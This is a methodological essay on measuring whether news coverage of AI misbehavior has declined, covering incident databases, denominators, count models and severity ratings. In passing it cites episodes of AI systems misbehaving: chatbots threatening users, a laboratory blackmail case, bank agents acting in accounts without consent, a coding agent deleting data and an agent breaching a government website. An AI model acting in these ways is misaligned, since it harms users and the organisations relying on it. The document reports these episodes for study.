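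If coverage of the twenty major incidents halved, the average number of reports per incident would fall by only 14 percent, to 3.8. Adding 300 minor incidents with two reports each would lower it by 11 percent, to 3.9, even if coverage of the existing incidents stayed the same. The two changes have similar effects on the average, but only the first would support the claim that interest is declining. Researchers should therefore also publish the median, the share of incidents with a single report, and the figures for the largest incidents.

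### Breaks that can imitate a trend

The AIID took in fewer reports than usual in 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute this to a limitation in data collection rather than to a decline in incidents. The three business students at George Washington University used software to group the database's reports by the similarity of their text and tracked how the groups changed over the years. Reports about robots and self-driving cars stood out from 2015 to 2018, and reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023.

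The shortfall in 2022 affects the growth figures in *Time*, which start from that year. If the editors entered only two-thirds of the reports they normally would have, a return to normal in 2023 would by itself look like 50 percent growth. Later additions may have filled some of the gap. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID's figures for past years keep changing.

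Chen and colleagues also found that reports about robots declined significantly after 2018, which they interpret as a shift in journalists' focus. Waning attention would produce such a decline, but robots may instead have had fewer accidents, or the people submitting articles may have become more interested in other subjects. Counting reports on a topic can't distinguish between these explanations.

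The number of entries also depends on how much work the editors can do. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes the AI Incident Database's tight budget and more than 5,000 reports collected and annotated by hand. An editor interviewed on the database's website says it can take a long time to find out when a harm first occurred and who developed the system. The database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. The first two figures are so similar that they may reflect the editors' working pace more than the number of harmful events.

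The counts also depend on what the editors choose to look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backward through older stories. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 came from Kosovo. He was looking for incidents that had received little or no attention abroad, so they probably have few reports each. Many of them took place in 2025, and adding them lowers that year's average number of reports per incident, even though the press covered Bing and Grok no differently.

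Counts for recent years are incomplete because some incidents are submitted years late. For example, Google's earthquake alerts failed to warn millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, but the incident did not enter the AIID until mid-2026.

The AIID publishes dated copies of the whole database, which allow a fairer comparison. A researcher could count the reports on Bing's threats in a copy from February 2024 and those on Grok's posts in a copy from July 2026, which would allow a year for reports on each episode to be added. The researcher should still apply the thirty-day coverage window, using the publication date stored with each report.

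The most serious break in AIM's data came in November 2024, between the Bing and Grok episodes, when the OECD replaced its classification method. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the old method, in which a smaller language model classified single sentences. The model was trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar sentences about other things. The old method's definition of an incident or hazard was broader than the present one and included unexpected events in which a system merely deviated from expected performance.

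In tests, the old model had a precision of 89 percent and a recall of 90 percent. But the test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 other examples, while very few news stories describe AI incidents. False alarms may therefore have made up a much larger share of what AIM collected before the change than they did in the tests. The OECD is relabeling the older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, comparing 2023 with 2025 mixes two definitions, and data downloaded today may differ from data downloaded next year.

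AIM also stops adding articles to an event four days after Event Registry first records it, far short of the thirty-day window. In Lugos and Gruppi's study of disasters and attacks, coverage didn't peak until day five. Suppose one episode gets 60 articles in its first four days and 40 afterward, and a later one gets 60 and then 10. Total coverage falls by 30 percent, but AIM would show 60 articles for both. If journalists who have grown used to misbehaving chatbots still report each new case but no longer follow it up, AIM's counts would not show the change.

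The OECD warns that articles published after the four-day cutoff are likely to become a separate event. A long-running story could therefore become several incidents with a few articles each. The description of the old method doesn't include this cutoff. If earlier entries collected articles for longer, the new rule alone would make coverage of each incident appear to fall from November 2024.

### Finding misbehavior among the entries

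Most tracker entries have little to do with AI systems misbehaving. AIM had a dozen entries dated 22 October 2026 and classed seven of them as incidents. One incident was Barclays' announcement that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, mainly because AI had made the bank more efficient. Others concerned a South Korean man who used smart glasses to cheat in an exam, and Ukrainian drone strikes that damaged Russian data centers. Entries classed as hazards included a Goldman Sachs forecast about employment and a demonstration of a powerful humanoid robot.

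The entry closest to misbehavior that day reported that American banks had found AI agents getting into customers' accounts and acting without consent. If layoffs, forecasts and cheating make up more of the entries over time, the average number of reports per incident will change for reasons unrelated to misbehavior.

AIM's own fields help only a little in filtering out irrelevant entries. Excluding hazards would remove forecasts and robot demonstrations, but probably also laboratory episodes such as Claude's blackmail. Another field records how independently the system acted. Four of the dozen entries had the highest level of autonomy: the bank agents, the humanoid robot, a hacking group's attack tool and the algorithms that choose posts on Facebook and Instagram. The hackers' tool apparently did what its users wanted, and the lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram concerns the design of the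 feeds. Filtering for high autonomy would therefore still return mostly irrelevant entries.

The AIID has a similar mixture. Atherton sorted the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 into themes. The largest theme was scams that used synthetic media. Chatbots, software agents and machines operating in the physical world accounted for 23 incidents, about a fifth of the total. Including false citations and similar errors in formal documents would raise the share to 30 percent.

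Searching the AIID by type of system could create a false trend. Editors now record the system involved in every new incident when the evidence allows, but Atherton and McGregor don't require them to add it when they revise older entries. A search for incidents tagged "chatbots" may therefore find a larger share of the relevant cases from recent years than from 2023.

The most reliable filter is to read each entry's summary and ask whether the system itself did something that its makers or users did not want. This would include a coding agent that deletes a database, but not a voice-cloning program that helps a scammer impersonate someone's daughter, if the program worked as designed. Some cases are harder to classify. Around the end of 2025, Grok made sexualized pictures of real women and minors at users' request, and xAI restricted the feature only after an outcry. The researcher should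 write a rule for such cases before looking at the report counts, and two people should apply it independently to a sample of entries.

Language models could do a first pass of the filtering. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that already uses them to classify AIID incidents, including by severity, which a later section covers. Whoever does the filtering should apply the same rule to the original articles in both years, because the OECD has changed the models that produce AIM's summaries and labels.

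### Events that never enter a tracker

An event that no journalist covers will almost never reach a news-based tracker, so it is circular to use trackers to find out whether the press has stopped paying attention. Every incident in AIM has at least one article, so its count can never be zero, which would be the clearest sign of indifference.

The missing zeros can hide a large decline. Suppose ten similar events occurred in both 2023 and 2025, and a tracker recorded every article about them:

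| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on each of the five bigger events | 5 | 3 |
| Articles on each of the five smaller events | 1 | 0 |
| True average per event | 3 | 1.5 |
| Events in the tracker | 10 | 5 |
| Tracker's average per incident | 3 | 3 |

Attention has halved, but the tracker's average is unchanged because the five smaller events are missing from it. The tracker instead shows half as many incidents, which someone might mistake for an improvement in safety.

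Incident trackers may miss events because similar ones have happened before. Mengesha and colleagues compare inclusion in a public database to a funnel: someone has to recognize that AI caused the harm, and the information has to reach someone who will report it. Acute, dramatic and novel events involving English-speaking consumers are the most likely to be included. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain neighborhoods in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. If novelty makes inclusion more likely, the fifth chatbot to threaten a user is less likely to be recorded than the first, and the database would lack some of the cases needed to detect habituation.

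*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses the AIID to build an index for insurers, identifies two opposing biases. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but the press covers fewer of them as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect "heavily dominates" but doesn't measure this. The AIID alone can't confirm it because the database doesn't include unreported incidents.

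Researchers need a list of events that doesn't depend on the news to get around this problem. Hellmeier and colleagues had one for protests, and California has one for driverless cars, because companies testing them there must report collisions to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those collisions with the AIID's driverless-car incidents month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it no higher than 0.20. Some mismatch is expected, since the AIID covers the whole world and favors striking events, while the state's records include minor bumps. Still, the AIID's incident counts were a poor guide to the number of collisions.

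A researcher could start from California's collision reports and count the articles about each collision, recording zero for those that no newspaper covered. The average across all collisions that injured someone might be, for example, eight articles in 2023 and four in 2025.

Chatbots have no comparable public list. The European Union's AI Act and a California law require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, but Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the threshold. Court filings, companies' own disclosures and complaints that users post online could supply a partial list. These sources are also biased. For instance, a lawsuit requires a plaintiff with the money and will to sue. But their biases differ from the press's, so they can reveal some events that journalists did not cover.

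Circularity is a much smaller problem for the best-known episodes. Any tracker would have included Grok's antisemitic posts even if they had received half as much coverage. For episodes of that size, researchers can use the names, dates and a few articles from a tracker to build search terms, then count the coverage in news databases.

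## Allowing for the growth of AI news

If news outlets write more about AI every year, they will probably write more about its failures too, even if editors find each failure less interesting than the last. Researchers can allow for this growth by dividing the number of reports by a *denominator*, a total such as all news articles or all AI articles from the same period. The choice of denominator can turn an increase into a decrease. Take two invented years:

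| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| AI stories | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Stories about AI misbehavior | 500 | 1,000 |
| Episodes | 10 | 40 |

These figures yield four measures of the trend, and no two of them agree:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 500 | 1,000 | Doubles |
| Share of all news | 0.05% | 0.125% | Rises 2.5-fold |
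| Share of AI news | 5% | 3.3% | Falls by a third |
| Reports per episode | 50 | 25 | Halves |

The raw count measures how much the press published about AI misbehavior. The 50 percent annual rise in incidents that Booth reported in *Time* also comes from a raw count, so it can't separate growing interest in AI's failures from growing interest in AI overall.

The share of all news about AI misbehavior rose from one story in 2,000 in the first year to one in 800 in the second. This measure also corrects for a shrinking archive, such as Media Cloud's, as long as the archive loses all kinds of articles at the same rate. If the total fell to 800,000 only because the database missed a fifth of all stories, the press actually published 1,250 stories about misbehavior in the second year, 2.5 times as many as in the first.

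The share of AI news measures how the press divided its AI coverage among subjects. Misbehavior's share fell from one AI story in 20 to one in 30. Only the last measure, reports per episode, can test the claim about waning attention, because that claim concerns how strongly the press reacted to the average episode.

A falling share of AI news is easy to mistake for a weaker reaction to each episode. The two are related as follows:

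share of AI news = episodes per AI story × reports per episode

In the example, episodes per thousand AI stories rose from 1 to 1.33 while reports per episode halved, so the share of AI news fell by a third. But if the 1,000 stories in Year 2 had covered 20 episodes instead of 40, each episode would have had 50 reports, as in Year 1, and the share would still have fallen by a third.

### The OECD's share of AI events

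The front page of the OECD's *AIM* has a chart of incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events. The OECD writes above the chart that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". That wording was still there in December 2026.

The chart counts clusters of articles rather than individual articles, so "all AI news" is a loose description. If the average AI event in the invented example had ten articles, the total would have been 1,000 events in the first year and 3,000 in the second. Episodes would have risen from 1 percent of events to 1.33 percent, even though the press wrote half as much about each one, so the OECD's share can move in the opposite direction from attention per episode.

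Incidents and hazards make up about 3 percent of the AI events the monitor examines, if it still examines about 1,000 a day. The monitor's total rose from about 18,935 entries around 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 around 5 December, or roughly 29 a day. The OECD's methodology gives two daily averages, 10 and 30, and this rate fits the higher one.

In January 2026, however, members of the team that built the monitor told a conference that the share was stable while the absolute number of incidents was increasing. They used the same denominator as the chart. The two descriptions may not conflict, since one person could call a drop from 3.2 to 3.0 percent stable and another a fall. They may also cover different periods.

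A third possible explanation for the decline is the change of method in November 2024. If the old method accepted more events than the new one, a chart that combined old and new labels would show a drop where they meet, and the drop would shrink as the OECD relabeled the older entries. Readers can test this explanation by checking whether the decline begins in that month, since there is no reason to expect journalists' interest to start falling then.

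The numerator includes many entries that have nothing to do with misbehavior, and it can also include later news about an old episode. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June 2026, but the monitor has an incident for the breach dated 10 November, because the government had responded by announcing an AI regulator.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds three patterns in the themes' share of coverage over time: increasing, intermittent and declining.

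The shares add up to 100 percent, so a surge in one theme lowers the others even if nobody has lost interest in them. If a theme accounts for 20 of 100 incidents in one month and 60 of 400 in a later month, its incidents have tripled but its share has dropped from 20 to 15 percent. A surge in deepfake scams could lower the chatbot share in this way without any change in how the press treats chatbots. The OECD study is therefore good evidence of which harms dominate the coverage, but weak evidence of whether journalists have grown used to any of them. Testing that would require counting the articles on each incident within a theme.

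### Narrower denominators

AI news covers far more than the behavior of AI systems. Journalists write about new products, investment, share prices, data centers and legislation, and growth in any of these lowers the share that goes to misbehavior. The 10,000 and 30,000 AI stories in the invented example might consist of the following:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Products and companies | 4,500 | 11,000 |
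| Investment and markets | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Policy and law | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Risk and safety, including misbehavior | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Other | 500 | 1,000 |
| All AI stories | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Financial news grew sixfold and accounts for most of the decline in misbehavior's share of AI news. Without financial news, that share falls only from 6.3 percent to 5.6 percent, a drop of about a ninth, compared with a third when it is included. As a share of stories about risk and safety, misbehavior rises from 33 to 40 percent. An investment boom does not show that editors have lost interest in hostile chatbots, so a decline that disappears when financial news is excluded is weak evidence of habituation.

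Passing mentions inflate the denominator too. An article about a bank's quarterly results may now include a sentence on the bank's use of AI, and a keyword search will count it as an AI story. The rule suggested earlier for reports, that the subject must appear in the headline or the first three paragraphs, should also apply to the denominator.

A drawback of dividing by news about AI risk and safety is that it can hide a real decline in coverage of misbehavior. If journalists lost interest in every AI risk at the same rate, misbehavior's share of risk news would stay constant. In the example, the share even rises, although the number of reports per episode halved. A denominator more closely related to misbehavior would remove more of the real change.

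News about the company responsible is another possible baseline. It works poorly for comparing Bing with Grok, because Microsoft is also in the news for Windows, video games and its earnings, while xAI was a young company known mainly for Grok. The same number of articles would be a much smaller share of Microsoft's coverage than of xAI's. Company news is more useful for comparing episodes at the same company, such as Gemini's pictures and the glue advice, which both involved Google.

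When coverage of an episode is divided by the company's total coverage, the total should exclude articles about the episode itself. Suppose a company has 400 articles about a scandal in a month and 100 about other things. The scandal's share of all its coverage is 80 percent, and doubling the scandal articles to 800 would raise that only to 89 percent. The ratio of scandal articles to other articles would double, from 4 to 8. Dividing by the company's total from the month before the episode has a similar effect, and also keeps follow-up stories set off by the scandal out of the denominator.

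No denominator is right for every purpose, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results and also publish the results using the others. If the measured decline appears whether the denominator is all AI news, AI news without finance, or all news, growth in any one kind of story is unlikely to explain it.

### The offset term

Dividing a count by a denominator discards information about how reliable the result is. Two misbehavior stories among 100 AI stories and 200 among 10,000 both come to 2 percent, but chance could easily have turned the two stories into none or four. *Counter culture*, a critique of how researchers analyze counts of animal behavior, makes this point about parent birds' visits to their chicks. Only 29 percent of the published studies it surveyed from one period, and 40 percent from a later one, analyzed the number of visits instead of a rate. It recommends keeping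 the raw number and accounting for the length of observation in the statistical model.

A count model does this with an *offset*, a term that adjusts the expected count for the size of the denominator. A simple version for AI episodes is:

log(expected reports) = a + b × years since 2023 + log(AI articles)

Here *a* sets the starting level, and *b* measures the yearly change that the growth of AI news does not account for. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the formula makes expected reports proportional to the number of AI articles. *Spatial Hurdle Models for Predicting the Number of Children with Lead Poisoning* uses a model with the same structure. The offset is the number of blood tests in each neighborhood, because testing more children will find more cases.

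Proportionality is an assumption, and a strong one. As Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, explain, an offset for observation time implies that doubling the time will, on average, double the count. They describe an alternative, which is to estimate the strength of the relationship from the data:

log(expected reports) = a + b × years since 2023 + c × log(AI articles)

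If *c* is 1, this is the offset again. If *c* is 0, the amount of AI news has no effect on coverage of an episode. At 0.5, coverage grows with the square root of AI news, so three times as much AI news brings about 1.7 times as many reports. In the invented example AI news tripled and reports per episode fell from 50 to 25. The size of the unexplained decline depends heavily on *c*:

| Value of *c* | Expected reports per episode in Year 2 | Actual reports | Unexplained decline |
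|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 25 | 71% |
| 1 | 150 | 25 | 83% |

The choice of *c* matters even more when coverage holds steady. If reports per episode had stayed at 50, a researcher would find a two-thirds decline by assuming *c* = 1 and no decline by assuming *c* = 0.

For single episodes, *c* seems more likely to be well below 1. A newspaper that goes from one AI reporter to three can cover more subjects, but it probably doesn't need three times as many articles about one rogue chatbot. But outlets that used to ignore AI may now report the larger episodes, which would raise *c*.

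We can test whether *c* differs from 1 by estimating it and checking whether its margin of error includes 1. However, the amount of AI news has probably risen over time. If every later episode also falls in a period with more AI news, we cannot use the model to distinguish a low *c* from a large yearly decline. We need episodes or outlets for which AI news did not rise in step with the calendar. A fixed panel of outlets helps because some will have tripled their AI coverage between 2023 and 2025 while others hardly changed theirs. *c* is well above zero if reports per episode declined much less in the first group than in the second, and close to zero if they changed by the same amount in both.

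A freely estimated coefficient can be implausible when there are few observations. Britain's Randomised Badger Culling Trial tested whether killing badgers reduces tuberculosis in cattle. Mills and colleagues defend a model in which the coefficient on the number of herds is free and culling reduces confirmed outbreaks by about 19 percent. Their critics reply in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* that the estimated coefficient was 0.04, which means that an area with twice as many herds would have only about 3 percent more outbreaks. They call this biologically implausible. Their alternative models, including one with an offset, did not show the same benefit from culling.

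That analysis had only 20 observations. A study of AI episodes may not have many more, and its estimate of *c* could be just as odd. Reporting the decline for several plausible values of *c*, as in the table above, is safer than relying on one estimate.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used an offset to adjust monthly counts of deepfake incidents for the availability of deepfake tools, which it estimated from the stars users had given eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each star's weight halved every two years. The model also included Google searches for "deepfake" to remove the effect of public attention. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series changed level in March 2022, about a year earlier. The search adjustment would not suit a study of attention, because search interest is part of what such a study measures.

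### Competition from other big stories

None of these denominators allows for other events in the week of an episode. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, measured how much such events affect coverage. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India the same day a student shot six classmates near Atlanta, and American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had reported an Indian storm of similar size.

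To find out whether this was typical, Eisensee and Strömberg checked whether the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN had mentioned each of some 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. The list came from a database that recorded deaths and the number of people affected, so it included disasters the networks never covered. About 10 percent of the disasters had made the news.

They measured competition with a figure called *news pressure*. For each newscast they added up the minutes given to the first three stories, then took the median across the networks. A dominant event lengthens the top stories. On the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, the first three stories together averaged sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour newscast, including advertisements in the half hour. They then averaged the daily figures over the 40 days after each disaster.

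An increase of 2.4 minutes in news pressure lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance was about 10 percent. The Olympic Games, which are unrelated to a disaster's severity, also reduced coverage significantly. Controlling for the numbers of people killed and affected hardly changed either result.

Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for "disaster fatigue", the idea that a disaster gets less coverage if it comes soon after another, and found the reverse. A disaster was about 7 percent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. This agrees with what Hellmeier and colleagues found for protests, and it has the same limitation, because three days is too short to show whether people tire of a subject over several years.

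The published news-pressure series ends in 2003, but the Vanderbilt archive has the story lengths needed to continue it. A researcher would average news pressure over each AI episode's thirty-day coverage window and check whether later episodes faced more competition from other news. The researcher would need to leave out the episode's own story, because a chatbot scandal that led the newscasts would itself raise the measured pressure. This problem was minor for disasters, where dropping every day on which the networks aired a disaster story hardly changed the results.

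A study of AI episodes should not include a separate term for each year, as Eisensee and Strömberg did. They added these terms because news pressure rose slightly over the decades, and the terms restrict the comparison to disasters within the same year. In a study of AI episodes, they would absorb any decline between 2023 and 2025, so the study could not answer its main question. Terms for the month are less harmful and may be useful, since in their data May and June were unusually quiet, while September and November were busy. If that pattern still holds, the glue advice and Claude's blackmail both came out at a time of year that favored coverage.

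Competition from other stories affects front pages and airtime more than article counts, so front pages and airtime are the best places to check whether the later AI episodes received less coverage only in weeks of high news pressure.

### Faster turnover of every subject

Attention to AI episodes may have become briefer because attention in general has. Besides finding the shorter life of Twitter hashtags described earlier, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues ran similar tests on a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Reddit comments and Google searches. In all of these, popularity rose and fell more steeply in later years, while the height of the peaks showed no clear trend.

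Traffic to Wikipedia articles and citations of scientific papers were exceptions, showing hardly any acceleration. The researchers suggest that popularity matters less in systems built around knowledge. The Wikipedia result helps test the claim about AI, because a shorter burst of Wikipedia views would be harder to attribute to a general speed-up than a shorter burst of posts. However, their Wikipedia data stop in 2017, and the site's readership has changed a good deal since.

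To explain the acceleration, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a mathematical model with three forces. People imitate one another, so a popular topic grows. The more they have recently read about it, the more it bores them. Other topics also compete for their limited attention. When the model's users produce and consume content faster, topics reach the same peak sooner and fade sooner. On Twitter, the weekly number of tweets containing a top-50 hashtag doubled from two million in late 2013 to four million at the end of 2016.

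Boredom in this model resembles habituation, but it wears off as old content gradually stops counting, so a topic can return at full strength. If that is right, Bing's threats in February 2023 should have had little effect on the reaction to Grok more than two years later, unless a steady supply of similar stories in between sustained the boredom. The model was fitted to hashtags, not AI news, so it offers only a reason for doubt.

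The practical remedy is to measure how long unrelated stories last. If coverage of an ordinary news story ran for 20 days in 2023 and 14 days in 2025, with the same peak and shape, its total coverage would drop by 30 percent. A 30 percent drop for AI episodes would then match the drop for ordinary stories, while a 50 percent drop would put AI coverage about 29 percent below the level expected from that comparison.

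### Scandals outside AI as a comparison group

Competition, faster turnover and losses from a news archive should affect a data breach or a product recall as well as a misbehaving chatbot. Corporate scandals unrelated to AI can therefore show how much coverage of AI episodes would have fallen anyway. In the invented example, reports per AI episode dropped from 50 to 25. The comparison might look like this:

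| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per AI episode | 50 | 25 | −50% |
| Reports per comparable scandal outside AI | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| AI episodes relative to other scandals | 1.25 | 0.83 | −33% |

Coverage of each AI episode has fallen by half, but it would have fallen by a quarter if it had followed the trend for the other scandals. The decline specific to AI is therefore one-third, measured against that trend. If coverage of the other scandals had also halved, there would be no sign that the press had become less interested in AI's failures in particular.

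The scandals should come from a list that doesn't depend on the news, such as official recall notices or the breach notifications that companies file with regulators. Otherwise the list would leave out scandals that nobody covered, a gap that AI incident trackers also have. Researchers should count reports in the same outlets, with the same thirty-day window, and record how much harm each scandal did.

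Fetzer and Garg (2025) tracked cross-border coverage of disasters in 466 news sources from 123 countries, using 135 million articles published since 2016, and compared media activity around each event. Coverage was strongly related to the number of deaths, but it was also heavily skewed toward earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and away from floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. A comparison group with many plane crashes in one year and many heat waves in the next would therefore show a false decline. The mix of scandals in the comparison group has to stay the same, just as the mix of AI episodes does.

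Data breaches seem the closest match to AI episodes, since they involve similar companies and readers, but they have two drawbacks. Readers and editors may have grown tired of breaches too, in which case a drop in AI coverage caused by the same fatigue would look normal. And the same technology reporters often cover both subjects. If AI takes up more of their time, they will write less about breaches, and comparing AI coverage with breach coverage will hide part of any decline. Food recalls and aviation safety failures avoid the second problem because other reporters cover them, though they resemble chatbot scandals less. Using several kinds of scandal and checking whether the results agree is better than relying on the closest match.

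A comparison with scandals outside AI also cannot correct for the growth of AI newsrooms, because that growth affects only AI coverage. To correct for it, a researcher could add a second group of AI events in which nothing went wrong, such as the launches of major new models. If reports per launch fell from 200 to 100 while reports per misbehavior episode fell from 50 to 25, the most likely explanation is that the press was spreading its AI coverage over more events. If reports per launch stayed at 200, the decline would be specific to misbehavior, and the main remaining explanations would be habituation and milder episodes.

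## Allowing for differences in severity

Milder episodes would get less coverage even if nobody had grown used to AI misbehavior. A fair comparison therefore has to hold severity constant. A chatbot that insults its users, a coding agent that deletes a company's data and a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide are not three repetitions of one event. In this invented example, the press covers each kind exactly as heavily in 2025 as in 2023, and only the mix changes:

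| | Reports on each episode | Episodes in 2023 | Episodes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot insults its users | 50 | 4 | 14 |
| Coding agent deletes a company's data | 150 | 4 | 4 |
| User dies after a chatbot encouraged self-harm | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| Average reports per episode | | 160 | 105 |

The average falls by 34 percent because there are more insulting chatbots, although no kind of episode gets less coverage than before.

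A change in the mix can also hide a decline. If the 2025 episodes had instead been two insults, four deletions and four deaths, the average would have risen to 230 reports per episode. A 30 percent cut in coverage of every kind would lower that to 161, almost the same as in 2023. The simplest correction is to find the 2025 average for each kind and weight those averages by the 2023 mix. This gives 112 reports per episode, which correctly shows the 30 percent decline.

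The actual mix of incidents did change. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose AI Incident Tracker classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), finds that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The share caused by a lack of capability or robustness shrank between 2021 and 2025, and the share that someone caused on purpose grew every year. The Initiative also reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, while the AIID's total grew by about half. These figures cover all AIID incidents, most of which are not misbehavior, so a researcher has to recalculate the mix for the episodes under study.

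Average severity in a news-based database can rise because press attention is falling. Rise to Peace's *What Makes a Terrorist Attack Notable* (2018) summarizes 1991 research by Weimann and Brosius, who noted that as coverage of terrorism became more frequent, an attack needed more victims to be covered. If editors likewise stopped writing about chatbots that merely insult people, the trackers would lose their mildest cases and average severity would rise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found fewer "negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content each year over seven years. The ratings alone aren't enough to determine whether the content got worse or the press became less willing to cover mild cases.

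### The MIT severity scale

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker rates severity. The original scale covers ten kinds of harm. Five are tangible: injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are toxic content, unequal treatment, invasions of privacy, and harm to people's rights or to democracy.

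Each incident gets a rating in every category, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The categories come from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), to which the tracker's developers added measurable criteria.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now lists thirteen kinds of harm, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the original ten. The addition of psychological harm matters for chatbots, because frightening or deluding a user did not clearly fit any of the original categories. Adding categories can raise an incident's highest rating but cannot lower it, so researchers should not compare highest ratings from the old version with those from the new.

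Mylius does not claim that a 3 in one category equals a 3 in another. A researcher who wants a single number therefore has to choose how to combine the ratings, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one incident has a 3 for property damage and a 1 in the other nine categories, while another has a 2 in four categories and a 1 in the other six. The first incident ranks higher by maximum rating (3 against 2) but lower by sum (12 against 14). Comparing incidents that did the same kind of harm is safer.

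A language model first reads all the reports on an incident, summarizes them and puts the harms in a structured list. In a second request, it rates each harm from that list alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to mistakes. In spot checks, roughly 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating 1 or 2 points away from a human's, and a few were further off. Errors were more common in qualitative categories than in ones with numbers. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* likewise predicts that data on tangible harm will be more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible harm. Severity ratings may therefore be less reliable for chatbots, which more often insult, threaten and mislead people than injure them.

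### How well two experts agreed

In June 2026 MIT published a small test of the ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the AIID's reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of each of the ten original kinds of harm in each incident, giving 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings. Eight language models rated the same incidents, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the consensus.

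The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when most ratings are the same. Suppose each expert gives ten of the 100 items a 3 and the rest a 1, and only four items get a 3 from both. The experts agree on 88 items, but two people who assigned their 3s at random would on average agree on 82, so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

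For severity, MIT used weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their size. Ratings of 1 and 2 incur a penalty of one point, and ratings of 1 and 4 incur a penalty of nine. The two experts' weighted kappa was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair". They agreed more closely on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, at 0.56.

Several of the models matched the consensus on severity more closely than the experts had matched each other. This comparison favors the models, because a consensus corrects some of each expert's mistakes and is easier to agree with than a single expert. The test also covered only ten incidents, and the ten ratings of each incident are not independent, so the true figure could be well above or below 0.31. The test supports using a good model in place of one human rater, but it gives no reason to treat the ratings of either as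 precise.

MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions. Researchers who saved ratings before the reclassification should download all years again, as they should with Google Trends.

### What noisy ratings do to a comparison

Researchers use severity ratings to estimate how much of a fall in coverage is due to episodes becoming milder. Random errors in the ratings make severity look less closely related to coverage than it is, so adjusting for the ratings removes too little of severity's effect.

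Suppose that real differences account for 30 percent of the variation in severity ratings among episodes of the same year, and random error accounts for the rest. (A weighted kappa of this kind is roughly such a share, so 30 percent is close to what MIT's experts achieved.) Suppose also that each step of severity adds 50 reports, that the average episode became one step milder between 2023 and 2025, and that interest stayed the same. Coverage would then fall by 50 reports per episode, say from 200 to 150. A regression using these ratings would estimate that a step of severity adds only 15 reports, so it would attribute 15 of the 50 lost reports to milder episodes and wrongly attribute the other 35 to waning attention.

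The error is in the opposite direction if episodes became more severe. Suppose average severity rose by one step and coverage stayed at 200 reports. If interest had not changed, there would have been 250 reports, so attention fell by the equivalent of 50 reports. The regression would predict 215 and show a decline of only 15.

Averaging several people's ratings of each episode helps a good deal. With five independent raters, the share of variation in the average score that is real would rise from 30 to 68 percent, and the false decline of 35 reports would shrink to 16. With ten raters, it would shrink to about 9. Asking one model five times would help less, because a model tends to make the same errors each time. In MIT's test, the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer on repeated runs an average of 94 percent of the time across the five kinds of classification.

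### Ratings that depend on the coverage

Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share. Every severity rating in the MIT tracker is based on news reports, and the number of those reports is the outcome in a study of attention. Heavy coverage turns up more victims and more detail about what happened to them, which can make the same event look worse.

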